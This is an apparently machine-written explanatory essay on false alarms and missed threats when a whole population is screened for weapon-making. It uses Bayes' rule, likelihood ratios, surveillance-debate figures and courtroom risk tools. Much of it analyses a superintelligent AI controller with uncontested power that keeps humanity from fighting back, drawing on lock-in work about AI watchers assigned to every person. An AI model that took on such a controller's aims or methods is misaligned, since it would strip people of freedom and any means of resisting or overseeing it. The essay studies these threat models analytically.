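# False alarms and missed threats when a whole population is monitored for weapon-making

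## The problem of finding rare weapon-makers among billions of people

Monitoring a whole population for weapon-making means watching everyone to find the few people who are making weapons. This is a screening problem, like testing a whole country for a rare disease or scanning all the traffic on a computer network for break-ins. In each case, the target is rare and the test is sometimes wrong.

The problem takes an extreme form when whoever monitors the population also holds uncontested power over all of humanity. The usual example of such a controller is a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms people at every intellectual task, though the statistics would be the same for a human government with the same reach. Suppose the controller wants a population that cannot fight back. It could remove industry, since people without machine tools, chemical plants or workshops have little to build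 a serious weapon with. But the same industry keeps eight billion people fed, housed and healthy, so the controller leaves it in place, forbids certain weapons, and monitors how people use it.

A weapon-maker here is a person who is actually making a weapon the controller forbids. Everyone else counts as innocent, whatever else they are doing. If machinists keep their lathes, the controller's security depends on telling the many innocent ones apart from the rare one who is using the same kind of lathe to arm a revolt.

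### The same tools serve both purposes

American legislators faced a small version of this problem in 2026. In May, New York enacted a 3D printer law that targets gun-making equipment instead of the people who make guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). A panel of experts is to set standards for an algorithm that compares every design a user submits with a library of firearm parts and rejects the ones that look similar. The mandate begins in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel finds the technology not yet feasible. California followed in September. Under its law, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), a printer would have to hold each job until an algorithm had evaluated the file, but only if the standards body ASTM International first publishes a suitable standard and the state's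 Department of Justice accepts it as proof that the technology can work. Neither state has settled how often the algorithm may be wrong.

Software that looks for gun parts by their shape will sometimes be wrong. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Los Angeles Times that harmless pipes or an S-shaped wall hanger might look like gun parts. Adafruit, which sells open-source hardware and so has a stake in the matter, added brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics to the list in 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*. A manager at Physna, which develops shape-matching software, countered that geometric search is mature and ready for the job. Both sides could be right, because software may match shapes very well and still not show what an object's owner means to do with it. A whole workshop can be just as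 ambiguous. A federal prosecutor, describing a man accused of making untraceable guns with a drill press, milling tools and a printer, said of his legally bought equipment, "It's all the tools that one might use for different manufacturing operations."

Printing is also an easy case because there is a file to inspect. Farmers, builders, repairers and teachers handle chemicals, metal stock and machinery that have no suspicious shape, and they handle far more than most weapon-makers would need, so possession and quantity alone are weak evidence of weapon-making.

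Somebody must also decide what the detector should find. Almost any heavy or sharp object can hurt a person, so the controller needs a list of the weapons that could threaten it. It then has to decide when weapon-making begins. Two people can own the same ordinary tools and differ only in that one plans to make a weapon. If the controller counts that person as a weapon-maker, it has more weapon-makers to find, and they are harder to tell apart from everyone else. If it waits until a weapon is half finished, the evidence is clearer but it has less time to act. The number of weapon-makers in the world depends on this choice, and on whether one counts over a month or a decade.

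### Terms

A detector is any procedure that uses what the controller observes about a person to decide whether to raise a flag, which is a judgement that the person may be a weapon-maker. Medicine and criminal justice already have terms for how well such procedures perform. The definitions below adapt those in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial.

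- The *base rate* is the share of the population who are weapon-makers during the period considered.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of weapon-makers whom the detector flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom the detector flags.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are in fact weapon-makers.
- The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how strongly a flag separates weapon-makers from innocent people.
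- The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the controller flags or acts.

Decision-makers usually need the positive predictive value, which is the probability that someone the detector flags is a weapon-maker. Unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which describe the detector itself, it also depends on how common weapon-makers are in the population being monitored. Habibzadeh remarks that doctors want to know how likely a patient with a positive test is to be sick, and rarely how likely a sick patient is to test positive.

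Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. That choice affects both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more weapon-makers but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. At one extreme, the controller flags everybody and misses nobody. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this in a footnote with the rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown. The rule identifies every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

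### From Bayes' rule to the likelihood ratio

Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and q for the false-positive rate. Pick a person at random. The chance that this person is a weapon-maker with a flag is πs. The chance that this person is an innocent with a flag is (1 − π)q. Every flag falls on one or the other, so the share of flags that fall on weapon-makers is

PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

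where PPV stands for positive predictive value. This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence.

A second form of the rule is easier to think with. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not. Among flagged people, weapon-makers stand to innocents as πs stands to (1 − π)q, which gives

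posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, in symbols, πs / ((1 − π)q) = (π / (1 − π)) × (s / q). The prior odds are the odds before the flag, and they come from the base rate alone. Everything that the detector contributes is in the likelihood ratio. Two detectors with the same likelihood ratio therefore give flags of exactly the same credibility, even if one of them catches 90% of weapon-makers and the other catches 9%.

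### One weapon-maker per million

If one person per million is a weapon-maker in a world of 8 billion people, there are 8,000 weapon-makers and 7,999,992,000 innocent people. The controller checks each person once, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-makers | 7,920 | 80 |
| Innocent people | about 80 million | about 7.92 billion |

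The check flags nearly all the weapon-makers, but it also flags a number of innocent people slightly smaller than the population of Germany. Dividing the 7,920 correct flags by the total number of flags gives a positive predictive value of about 0.0001, which means about one flag in 10,000 is correct. The odds form is a quicker way to calculate this. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of about 1 to 10,100 that a flagged person is a weapon-maker.

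The flag raises the probability that a person is a weapon-maker about a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A one-in-ten-thousand chance is still far too low to justify treating the person as guilty.

For half of all flags to be right, the posterior odds must be 1, so the likelihood ratio must equal (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of weapon-makers in the population. At one weapon-maker per million, that is 999,999, or about one million. More generally, Pollanen states that for a share α of flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be at least (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π). The first two rows below come from Pollanen's table of likelihood ratios, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

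| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for half of flags to be right | Likelihood ratio for nine in ten to be right | False-positive rate that allows half, at 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 89,991 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Better sensitivity would barely help. If the detector caught every weapon-maker at the same false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 99 to 100. The improvement has to come from cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of about ten thousand, so that the detector flags fewer than 8,000 innocent people worldwide.

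Rescaling a detector's scores does not help it separate weapon-makers from everyone else either. It can make the scores accurate as probabilities, so that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of guilt. But Pollanen proves that if the rescaling keeps people in the same order, the likelihood ratio at every threshold stays the same.

The courtroom tools that Pollanen reviews have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. At a base rate of 3%, a tool would need a ratio of 32 for its flags to be right half the time. At a base rate of one in a million, it would need a ratio about thirty thousand times higher than that. The comparison is loose, since the courtroom tools predict future violence from administrative records, while a controller would be looking for weapon-making already under way and would have far more information. But any kind of detector, including human judgement, would need the same ratios.

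A likelihood ratio for the whole population can also hide differences between groups. Pollanen uses a simplified model of a tool that counts recorded risk markers. The model shows that if innocent members of one group pick up more markers than innocent members of another, flags on the first group are less reliable, even when both groups contain the same share of real offenders. Pollanen is concerned with heavily policed neighbourhoods, but farmers and machinists would face much the same problem if a controller used tools and chemicals as markers.

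The example uses a base rate of one per million for illustration, since nobody has measured how many people would make weapons under such a controller. With the same detector, about one flag in 11 would be correct if the rate were one per thousand, compared with about one in ten million if it were one per billion. The example also assumes that each person is judged only once. A controller that repeated the check every day, with independent errors each time, would produce another 80 million false flags daily.

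### The base-rate fallacy

Most people who hear that a test is 99% accurate assume that a positive result is 99% likely to be true. This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judging a probability by intuition ignore how common the thing was to begin with. The detector above works as specified, and the mistake is to read "99%" as the chance that a flagged person is guilty.

The classic statement of this point in security is a paper on computer intrusions, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which Axelsson developed into a longer article in 2000. Axelsson opens with a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

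Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions happen daily, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. That base rate of 2 in 100,000 is about twenty times higher than in the world example. Even if the system detects every intrusion, its false-positive rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, the network's single security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise an attack.

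When he compared this standard with published tests, a few detectors came close, but several missed it by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that detectors that look for unusual behaviour still had this problem. Their false-positive rates were typically around 1 in 100 and only rarely as low as 1 in 1,000. Using one large network's traffic from 2011, Erbacher estimated that a single such tool would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift just to look at its false alarms.

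Erbacher also objects to measuring success by "accuracy", the share of all judgements that are correct, because innocent cases make up almost all of the total. In the world example, a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.9999% accurate but would catch no weapon-makers, while the detector described above is only 99% accurate.

None of this settles how to respond to a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every alarm is costly and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for waiting before responding. Axelsson called his base rates subjective and wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could. His limit also depended partly on the security officer, who would learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even when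 there were few enough to investigate them all. A superintelligent controller would not necessarily learn to ignore them.

### Three positions

One position is that rarity defeats population-wide detection, because the vast majority of flags will be false however good the technology becomes. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed an argument of this kind about American surveillance for terrorists in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006). A second position is that a superintelligent controller escapes this limit because it can give every flagged person unlimited follow-up (further observation, questioning or search), in stages that each check only the people flagged in the previous one. The third is that such a controller still faces the limit, as a choice between intrusion and missed threats. Intrusion is what monitoring, follow-up and mistaken action do to innocent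 people, and missed threats are the weapon-makers whom the controller fails to stop before their weapons are usable.

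## The case that rarity defeats population-wide detection

American critics of data mining for terrorists developed the sceptical case in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Data mining means searching large stores of records for patterns that can be used to predict what people will do. The Pentagon had planned a programme called Total Information Awareness, which would have collected records on everybody and searched them for signs of a plot. Congress ended its funding in 2003, but journalists reported that the research continued elsewhere in government. The critics had in mind ordinary police forces and intelligence agencies with limited staff and money, not a controller with uncontested power.

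### A trillion events and ten plots

In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (March 2006), Schneier assumed that Americans generate about a trillion events a year that a system might examine, or roughly ten emails, phone calls, purchases and web visits per person per day. He assumed that ten of those trillion events are terrorists plotting. He also assumed that the system misses one real plot in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one innocent event in 100, error rates he considered unrealistically low.

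One per cent of a trillion is ten billion false alarms, or a billion for every plot the system finds. The police would have to investigate 27 million apparent plots a day to find about one real plot a month. Even a false-positive rate of one in a million, which Schneier called absurd, would produce about 2,750 false alarms a day, and he expected a system with a rate that low to miss some of the ten plots.

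Schneier thought data mining could work for other problems. Credit-card companies successfully search their transactions for signs of theft. Thieves tend to follow a pattern, such as buying luxury goods and things that are easy to resell. They are also common, misusing about 10 million of the 900 million cards in the United States each year. A false alarm leads only to a phone call, which cardholders don't mind if it is infrequent. The higher base rate also makes Schneier's imaginary detector far more reliable. Run once over all those cards, it would catch nearly all of the 10 million stolen ones and wrongly flag about 8.9 million good ones, so more than half of its alarms would be right, compared with about one in a billion for terrorist plots.

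A reader of Schneier's blog who signed as Tank called the comparison rigged, because it counts cards on one side and events on the other. Another reader, who built detection tools for the military, agreed. They had a point. If the system judged each of 300 million Americans once a year, with the same 1% error rate, it would flag 3 million innocent people instead of 10 billion innocent events. That is still more than any police force could investigate, but the number is over 3,000 times smaller. A detector that weighs a person's records for a whole year also has much more information than one that looks at a single phone call, so its error rate could be lower than 1%.

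Four months later, Schneier reprinted a calculation that does count people. Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, assumed that 1,000 terrorists lived among 300 million Americans and tried three levels of accuracy.

| Share of terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 30,000 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 23% |

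Rudmin called even the last system useless, and concluded that it is "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to be an effective way of finding terrorists. Schneier endorsed this conclusion, although his own essay had made a weaker argument. It treated security as a trade-off, so a system is worth having if the attacks it stops outweigh the money spent and the liberty lost.

### Few past cases to learn from

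Schneier had said that terrorism lacks a well-defined profile. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained why it would be hard to get one. A card company learns what fraud looks like from many thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently. Jonas and Harper concluded that nobody could build a valid predictive model from so few examples.

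The fallback is to flag anything unusual. Jonas and Harper thought this could do worse than searching at random, because almost everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can take care to act normally.

An expert committee reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It stressed that banks and card companies find out which transactions were fraudulent and can correct their software. Agencies that hunt terrorists seldom get this feedback, because there are so few terrorists to learn from. Their records are also patchy, and linking databases brings in the errors of the worst one. The committee expected that searching for anomalies without a clear idea of what a threat looks like would turn up mostly harmless behaviour and overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators. It judged automated identification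 of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable.

Having few cases also makes a detector hard to test. The National Research Council committee discussed planting records modelled on the September 11 hijackers in a large database and checking whether the software found them. Its members considered this a minimum test, since finding a past plot doesn't show that the software would find an unprecedented one. A controller that had caught only a handful of weapon-makers could learn a good deal about how often its detector flags innocent people, but much less about what share of weapon-makers it catches.

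The committee also did not expect much help from monitoring people's faces and bodies. It found good scientific support for detecting simple emotions this way, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee a month after their paper came out. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) argued that they had looked for patterns at the wrong level. Attacks are rare, but many of the steps that lead up to them, such as identity theft, money transfers and acquiring weapons, are much more common. Analysts can model each step separately and combine the results. They can also ask a "red team" to plan attacks as a real enemy would, and look for the traces that such plans would leave. Harper (2007), testifying the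 same day, repeated that the false positives would expose law-abiding people to investigation for lawful behaviour.

Taipale's reply is probably stronger when applied to weapon-makers than to terrorists in general. A weapon has to work, which limits how someone can build it, so a controller could work out some of the signs from engineering without needing past cases. The National Research Council committee made a similar allowance for terrorists who have few ways of attacking a particular target. But each preparatory step also has innocent explanations, and a controller that leaves industry in place will see those steps all the time.

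Jonas and Harper's best example is a list that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. Asher programmed Seisint's computers to pick out people in America with traits he associated with terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. An early search returned 32,000 names. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because over 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew about the plot.

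The list looks much better when judged by its likelihood ratio. It included five of the 19 hijackers, a sensitivity of 26%. The other 1,195 names, out of nearly 300 million people, give a false-positive rate of about four in a million. Together these rates give a likelihood ratio of about 66,000, more than ten thousand times that of the courtroom tools described earlier. A police force could also interview 1,200 people. But hindsight undermines this result. Asher searched for people who resembled attackers already in the news, and nobody knows how his program would have done a month earlier, or against attackers from another background.

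Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects instead. American agencies had already linked two of the hijackers to al-Qaeda. Both men lived in San Diego under their own names, and one was in the phone book. They and the other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card, so one suspect could have led to the next. The base rate is far higher among a known plotter's associates than in the general public, so by Bayes' rule the same evidence makes guilt much more probable. But this method needs a first suspect, and a weapon-maker who works alone may have no guilty associates who could lead investigators to him.

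### Fifteen coincidences out of a thousand

Requiring more evidence before raising a flag does not necessarily solve the problem. A single odd purchase means little, and Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* how even fifteen suspicious facts about the same person can be less damning than they seem.

A hypothetical system tracks 1,000 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as places visited and goods bought. For each attribute, 0.5% of innocent people match a suspicious profile by chance. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

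The probability that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. The probability of a false match is far higher because the system accepts any 15 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 from 1,000. In a large enough population, some innocent person will therefore match 15 attributes by coincidence.

To get the right answer, start with the average. An innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes by chance. When there are many independent opportunities for something rare to happen, the number of times it does happen closely follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average, λ. The chance of at least m matches is

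P(m or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

With λ = 5 and m = 15, the probability of flagging an innocent person is 0.000226, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people. If one person per million is a weapon-maker and the system catches every one, fewer than one flag in 200 is correct.

Collecting more data makes this worse if the threshold stays the same, because every new attribute gives innocent people another chance to match. The first row below is Pollanen's example, and the other rows use the same formula.

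| Attributes tracked | Average chance matches | Innocent people flagged per million, at 15 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | about 10,300 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 83,500 |
| 3,000 | 15 | about 534,000 |

Pollanen also gives the example of a border system that starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of a match, and flags travellers at five matches. If its data grow by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller matches five attributes after about four years, and the system then flags more than half of innocent travellers. Raising the threshold to ten would delay this by less than two years. Pollanen treats the four years as the system's reliable lifetime, which is generous, because by the same formula it would wrongly flag about four travellers in every thousand on its first day.

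But a controller can raise the threshold as it collects more data. If it doubles both, flagging people at 30 matches out of 2,000, the formula gives only one false flag per four million innocent people. Pollanen's claim that no threshold adjustment can prevent failure beyond a certain scale is therefore too strong if failure means false flags. Pollanen also counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag even one innocent person anywhere, and a controller could easily tolerate that.

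Pollanen accepts that precision eventually approaches 100% as the threshold rises, but by then the system flags almost nobody and might not catch any weapon-makers. Whether an intermediate threshold would be useful depends on how many attributes weapon-makers match, which Pollanen does not try to estimate.

Suppose weapon-makers match 20 of the 1,000 attributes on average, with a Poisson distribution. A threshold of 20 matches would catch about half of them and flag about one innocent person in three million. If one person in a million is a weapon-maker, about six in ten flags would be correct, so the attributes would together make a very good detector even though each is weak evidence on its own.

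If the controller adds 1,000 attributes that have nothing to do with weapons, everyone picks up an average of five more chance matches. The threshold that catches half of the weapon-makers rises to 25. At that threshold, the system flags 47 innocent people per million, and only about one flag in 90 is correct. Schneier wrote that throwing more hay on the pile does not make the needle easier to find, which is true of a system that simply counts matches. A better system would give more weight to the attributes that matter and ignore the rest. Those attributes are easiest to identify from past cases, but Jonas and Harper objected that there are hardly any.

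These figures also assume that an innocent person's matches are independent, but in real life they cluster. Somebody who takes up metalworking may match a dozen attributes in a month. Such clusters push more innocent people over any given threshold. By a rough formula that Pollanen calls heuristic, a year of daily observations amounts to only about six independent ones if habits persist for a month. Pollanen could not check any of this against operational surveillance data because such data are usually secret.

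### What courtroom tools achieve

Pollanen's study of pretrial risk tools has data on real people. Before trial, police in most American jurisdictions re-arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony. The table shows how a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4, in the middle of the published range, performs at those rates. The last row extends the calculation to weapon-makers.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for half of flags to be right | Share of flags that are right at a ratio of 4 | People flagged for each correct flag |
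|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 32 | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 | 8% | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.0004% | about 250,000 |

The study's worked example applies COMPAS, a commercial tool, to 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who went on to commit violent offences and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. About 47% of its flags were right, but only because the study used a broad definition of violent reoffending that covered 17.3% of defendants. At a base rate of 3%, about 12% of its flags would be right.

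Recalibration, the rescaling of scores discussed earlier, cannot raise a tool's likelihood ratio. That takes new information, or a better use of the old.

Pollanen's Surveillance Ceiling theorem formalizes the earlier point about groups whose innocent members pick up more risk markers. In its numerical example, 3% of each of two groups are offenders, and the tool counts how many of ten risk markers, such as past arrests, each person has. Each marker appears on 15% of innocent people in the lightly policed group and 35% of those in the heavily policed group. The tool catches 62.4% of offenders in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1.1% of innocent people in the first and 14.8% in the second. As a result, 64% of its flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. At any given counting threshold, flags are less reliable in the heavily policed group, so its best achievable precision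 cannot exceed the lightly policed group's. Consistent with this, Black defendants in the Broward County data had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and COMPAS wrongly flagged them 2.9 times as often, although Pollanen does not claim that policing caused the difference.

The theorem assumes a simplified model in which the tool only counts markers and offenders look identical in both groups. If offenders in the heavily policed group also pick up somewhat more markers, the gap in precision narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold. Actual tools may weight markers differently or combine them in more complicated ways, and for those tools the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

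Violent re-arrest is also 20,000 to 50,000 times more common than weapon-making would be at a rate of one per million, though a controller would not be limited to arrest records. Pollanen doubts that criminal histories contain anything close to the extra signal needed, but worries that saying so will encourage governments to collect more invasive data, which Pollanen opposes. A controller that no court could restrain might well collect such data.

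### From weak evidence to impossibility

The arithmetic shows that when weapon-makers are rare, a single flag is weak evidence unless the detector is extraordinarily good. To conclude that monitoring everyone cannot find them, sceptics must also assume that the controller has little capacity for follow-up and that the evidence would stay weak however closely the controller looked.

Schneier considers 27 million alarms a day a disaster because police officers have to investigate them. Jonas and Harper say budgets make it impractical to investigate 3 million, 15 million or 30 million citizens. The National Research Council committee pointed to the limited number of analysts and to terrorists who disguise what they do. But it thought data mining could help counterterrorism investigators decide where to spend their time, provided that nobody was arrested or searched based on a data-mining result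 alone.

Rudmin left these premises out, and readers of Schneier's blog objected within the hour. One, klassobanieras, pointed out that a 1% chance of guilt means looking at 100 people to find one terrorist, "which seems rather useful to me". Another said that 100% accuracy and zero misidentification were straw-man standards. Several criticized Rudmin's comparison of a 50% chance to a coin flip. Flipping a coin for every American would select 150 million people, of whom one in 300,000 would be a terrorist, the same rate as in the whole population. Rudmin's best system selects 3,900 people, 900 of them terrorists, so it is useful even though it is far from perfect.

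Taipale had the same complaint about a marketing example in Jonas and Harper's paper, which says that a mailing with a response rate of about 5% has a false-positive rate above 90%. But if only 2.5% of the general public would have responded, the retailer has halved the cost of finding each customer. Analysts call this improvement "lift", and Taipale argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency allocate its limited resources better.

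Other readers defended Rudmin. One noted that even on the most optimistic figures, three in four flagged people are innocent, and added that British police had recently shot an innocent man by accident. Another said that 30,000 false positives might seem few, but not to the 30,000 people whose lives were ruined. A reader called Tamas probably gave the best reply to both camps, which was that deciding whether to use a system takes more than a probability. One also has to say how bad it is to miss a terrorist and how bad it is to suspect an innocent person, and Rudmin had said neither.

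Jonas and Harper's own medical example shows that the objection to false positives depends on how they are followed up. In it, a test that is 99% accurate screens for a disease that affects one American in a thousand, and a biopsy confirms each positive result. Testing all 300 million people would find 297,000 patients and put nearly 3 million healthy people through a needless biopsy. If a second blood test could confirm the result instead, the proportion of false positives would be the same, but far fewer people would object to the screening. Follow-up on a suspected weapon-maker could likewise range from a glance at a purchase record to a search of the person's home. Even the milder follow-up would intrude on innocent people because, as the National Research Council committee noted, no system without a near-perfect profile can examine only guilty people's records.

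Follow-up that took little staff time would deal with the shortage of investigators, but the signal could still be weak. Rereading the same ambiguous records doesn't increase the likelihood ratio, just as recalibrating a score doesn't. Follow-up strengthens the signal only if it finds something that differs between weapon-makers and innocent people.

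## The case that unlimited follow-up removes the limit

Two machinists may look alike at first, but an investigator who watches them for long enough will see one finish a pump and the other a weapon. The case for unlimited follow-up rests on the fact that longer and closer investigation tends to reveal such differences. On this view, false alarms are a problem only when there are too few investigators to check them, and a controller with unlimited tireless investigators has no such shortage.

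Suppose an investigator needs an hour to settle a flag. In the example of one weapon-maker per million, 40,000 people would need a year to settle the 80 million false flags. That is a little more than the number of police officers in New York City. If the controller repeated the check every day, it would need over 14 million investigators. No police force is anywhere near that size, but a controller with capable AI could have the AI investigate, so it would need computers instead of more people.

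The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this argument about the United States in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He says the constitution does not protect data people give to their bank, phone company or internet provider. In his view, mass surveillance is therefore already legal there, and only a lack of manpower has held it back.

### One loyal watcher per person

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most developed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, where they ask whether an institution could hold on to power for millions of years. They assume the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and any number of AI systems that reliably share its goals. They also assume AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they focus on roughly human-level systems because they don't think the argument needs superintelligence.

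Loyal AI systems would run the army, the power stations and the factories, so people could not bring the institution down by refusing to work. They would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each person around the clock. By assumption, this would work at least as well as having a loyal human constantly watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues concede that the watchers would sometimes make mistakes. But a serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many steps, several of them clearly dangerous, and the institution could learn from every mistake it noticed.

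A watcher who misses most dangerous steps can still catch nearly everyone if a plot takes many steps. If the watcher recognizes each step as dangerous with probability d, independently of the others, a plot of k steps goes unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^k. With 20 steps and a 20% chance of recognizing each one, that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Of 8,000 weapon-makers, about 92 would finish unnoticed.

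But innocent people also take many steps that could be misread. Suppose innocent machinists each do 20 things a month that could be part of making a weapon, and the watcher misreads one in a thousand of these acts. About 21% of the machinists would then set off at least one false alarm within a year. Finnveden and colleagues discuss the mistakes that let a rebel through, but not false alarms. False alarms may not matter much in their set-up, since a watcher already assigned to someone full-time can respond to one by continuing to watch. They matter more if an alarm leads to a search or an arrest.

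Finnveden and colleagues also think an institution would need much less than a watcher for everyone. It would have to control access to military power and stop people from escaping into space to build a rival civilization, and it might have to limit the spread of some ideas. An opponent building a rival army would be easy to spot without much surveillance. An opponent trying to destroy the institution would have to cause destruction worldwide, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. They add that any civilization would have to guard against weapons that powerful, whether or not it wanted to lock in its institutions. They call this part of their argument more speculative and are mainly unsure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world with a single centre of power.

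This makes it easier for the controller to decide what to forbid. If home-made rifles can't threaten the controller, it can leave them off its list and look only for the few weapons that could. Making one of those will probably take more steps, equipment and time, which leaves more to detect.

Unlimited follow-up is weakest against a person who has their own AI system. Finnveden and colleagues note that a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the technological frontier or ban any AI better than its own. A superintelligent controller with uncontested power would presumably meet that requirement from the start.

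### A monitor around every neck

In one thought experiment about total coverage, from the literature on catastrophic risks, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human officer.

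The officer watches and listens, and can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view. If that doesn't settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Only the small fraction of wearers who carry on after repeated warnings are arrested. In another version, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

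This is staged screening, and most of the stages are mild. After a false alarm, a stranger usually just pays brief attention to the wearer or asks them a question. In terms of Jonas and Harper's medical example, the first few follow-ups are closer to a second blood test than to a biopsy.

In the thought experiment, monitoring becomes affordable at about $140 per person per year, a price at which covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. Its author thought falling prices for cameras, storage and computing might soon bring that within reach, but took no position on whether the system would be desirable overall. It could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, which is the controller's whole purpose in this problem. It could also let a majority impose its views on everyone else, and make people guarded and conventional because everything they did was recorded.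 Safeguards might reduce these dangers, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system.

In the paper, the system's success also depends on three things that more officers would not change: how long the weapon takes to make, how visible the work is, and whether the work looks different from things people should remain free to do.

### Evidence in bits

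The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much follow-up the controller needs. Each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a person is a weapon-maker. In general,

bits of evidence = log₂(likelihood ratio)

At a base rate of one in a million, the odds start at 1 to 999,999. Raising them to even takes log₂(999,999), or about 20, bits of evidence. Raising them from even to 99 to 1, which is 99% certainty, takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of about 27. A flag from the detector in the example has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it also supplies 6.6 bits.

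| Base rate | Bits to reach even odds | Bits to reach 99% | Number of such flags that supply the bits for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 person in 8 billion | 32.9 | 39.5 | 6.0 |

The amount of evidence the controller needs grows only with the logarithm of how rare weapon-makers are. If they become a thousand times rarer, the controller needs ten more bits of evidence, or one and a half more flags. Even if there were only one weapon-maker on Earth, six flags in a row would make it about 99% likely that the controller had the right person.

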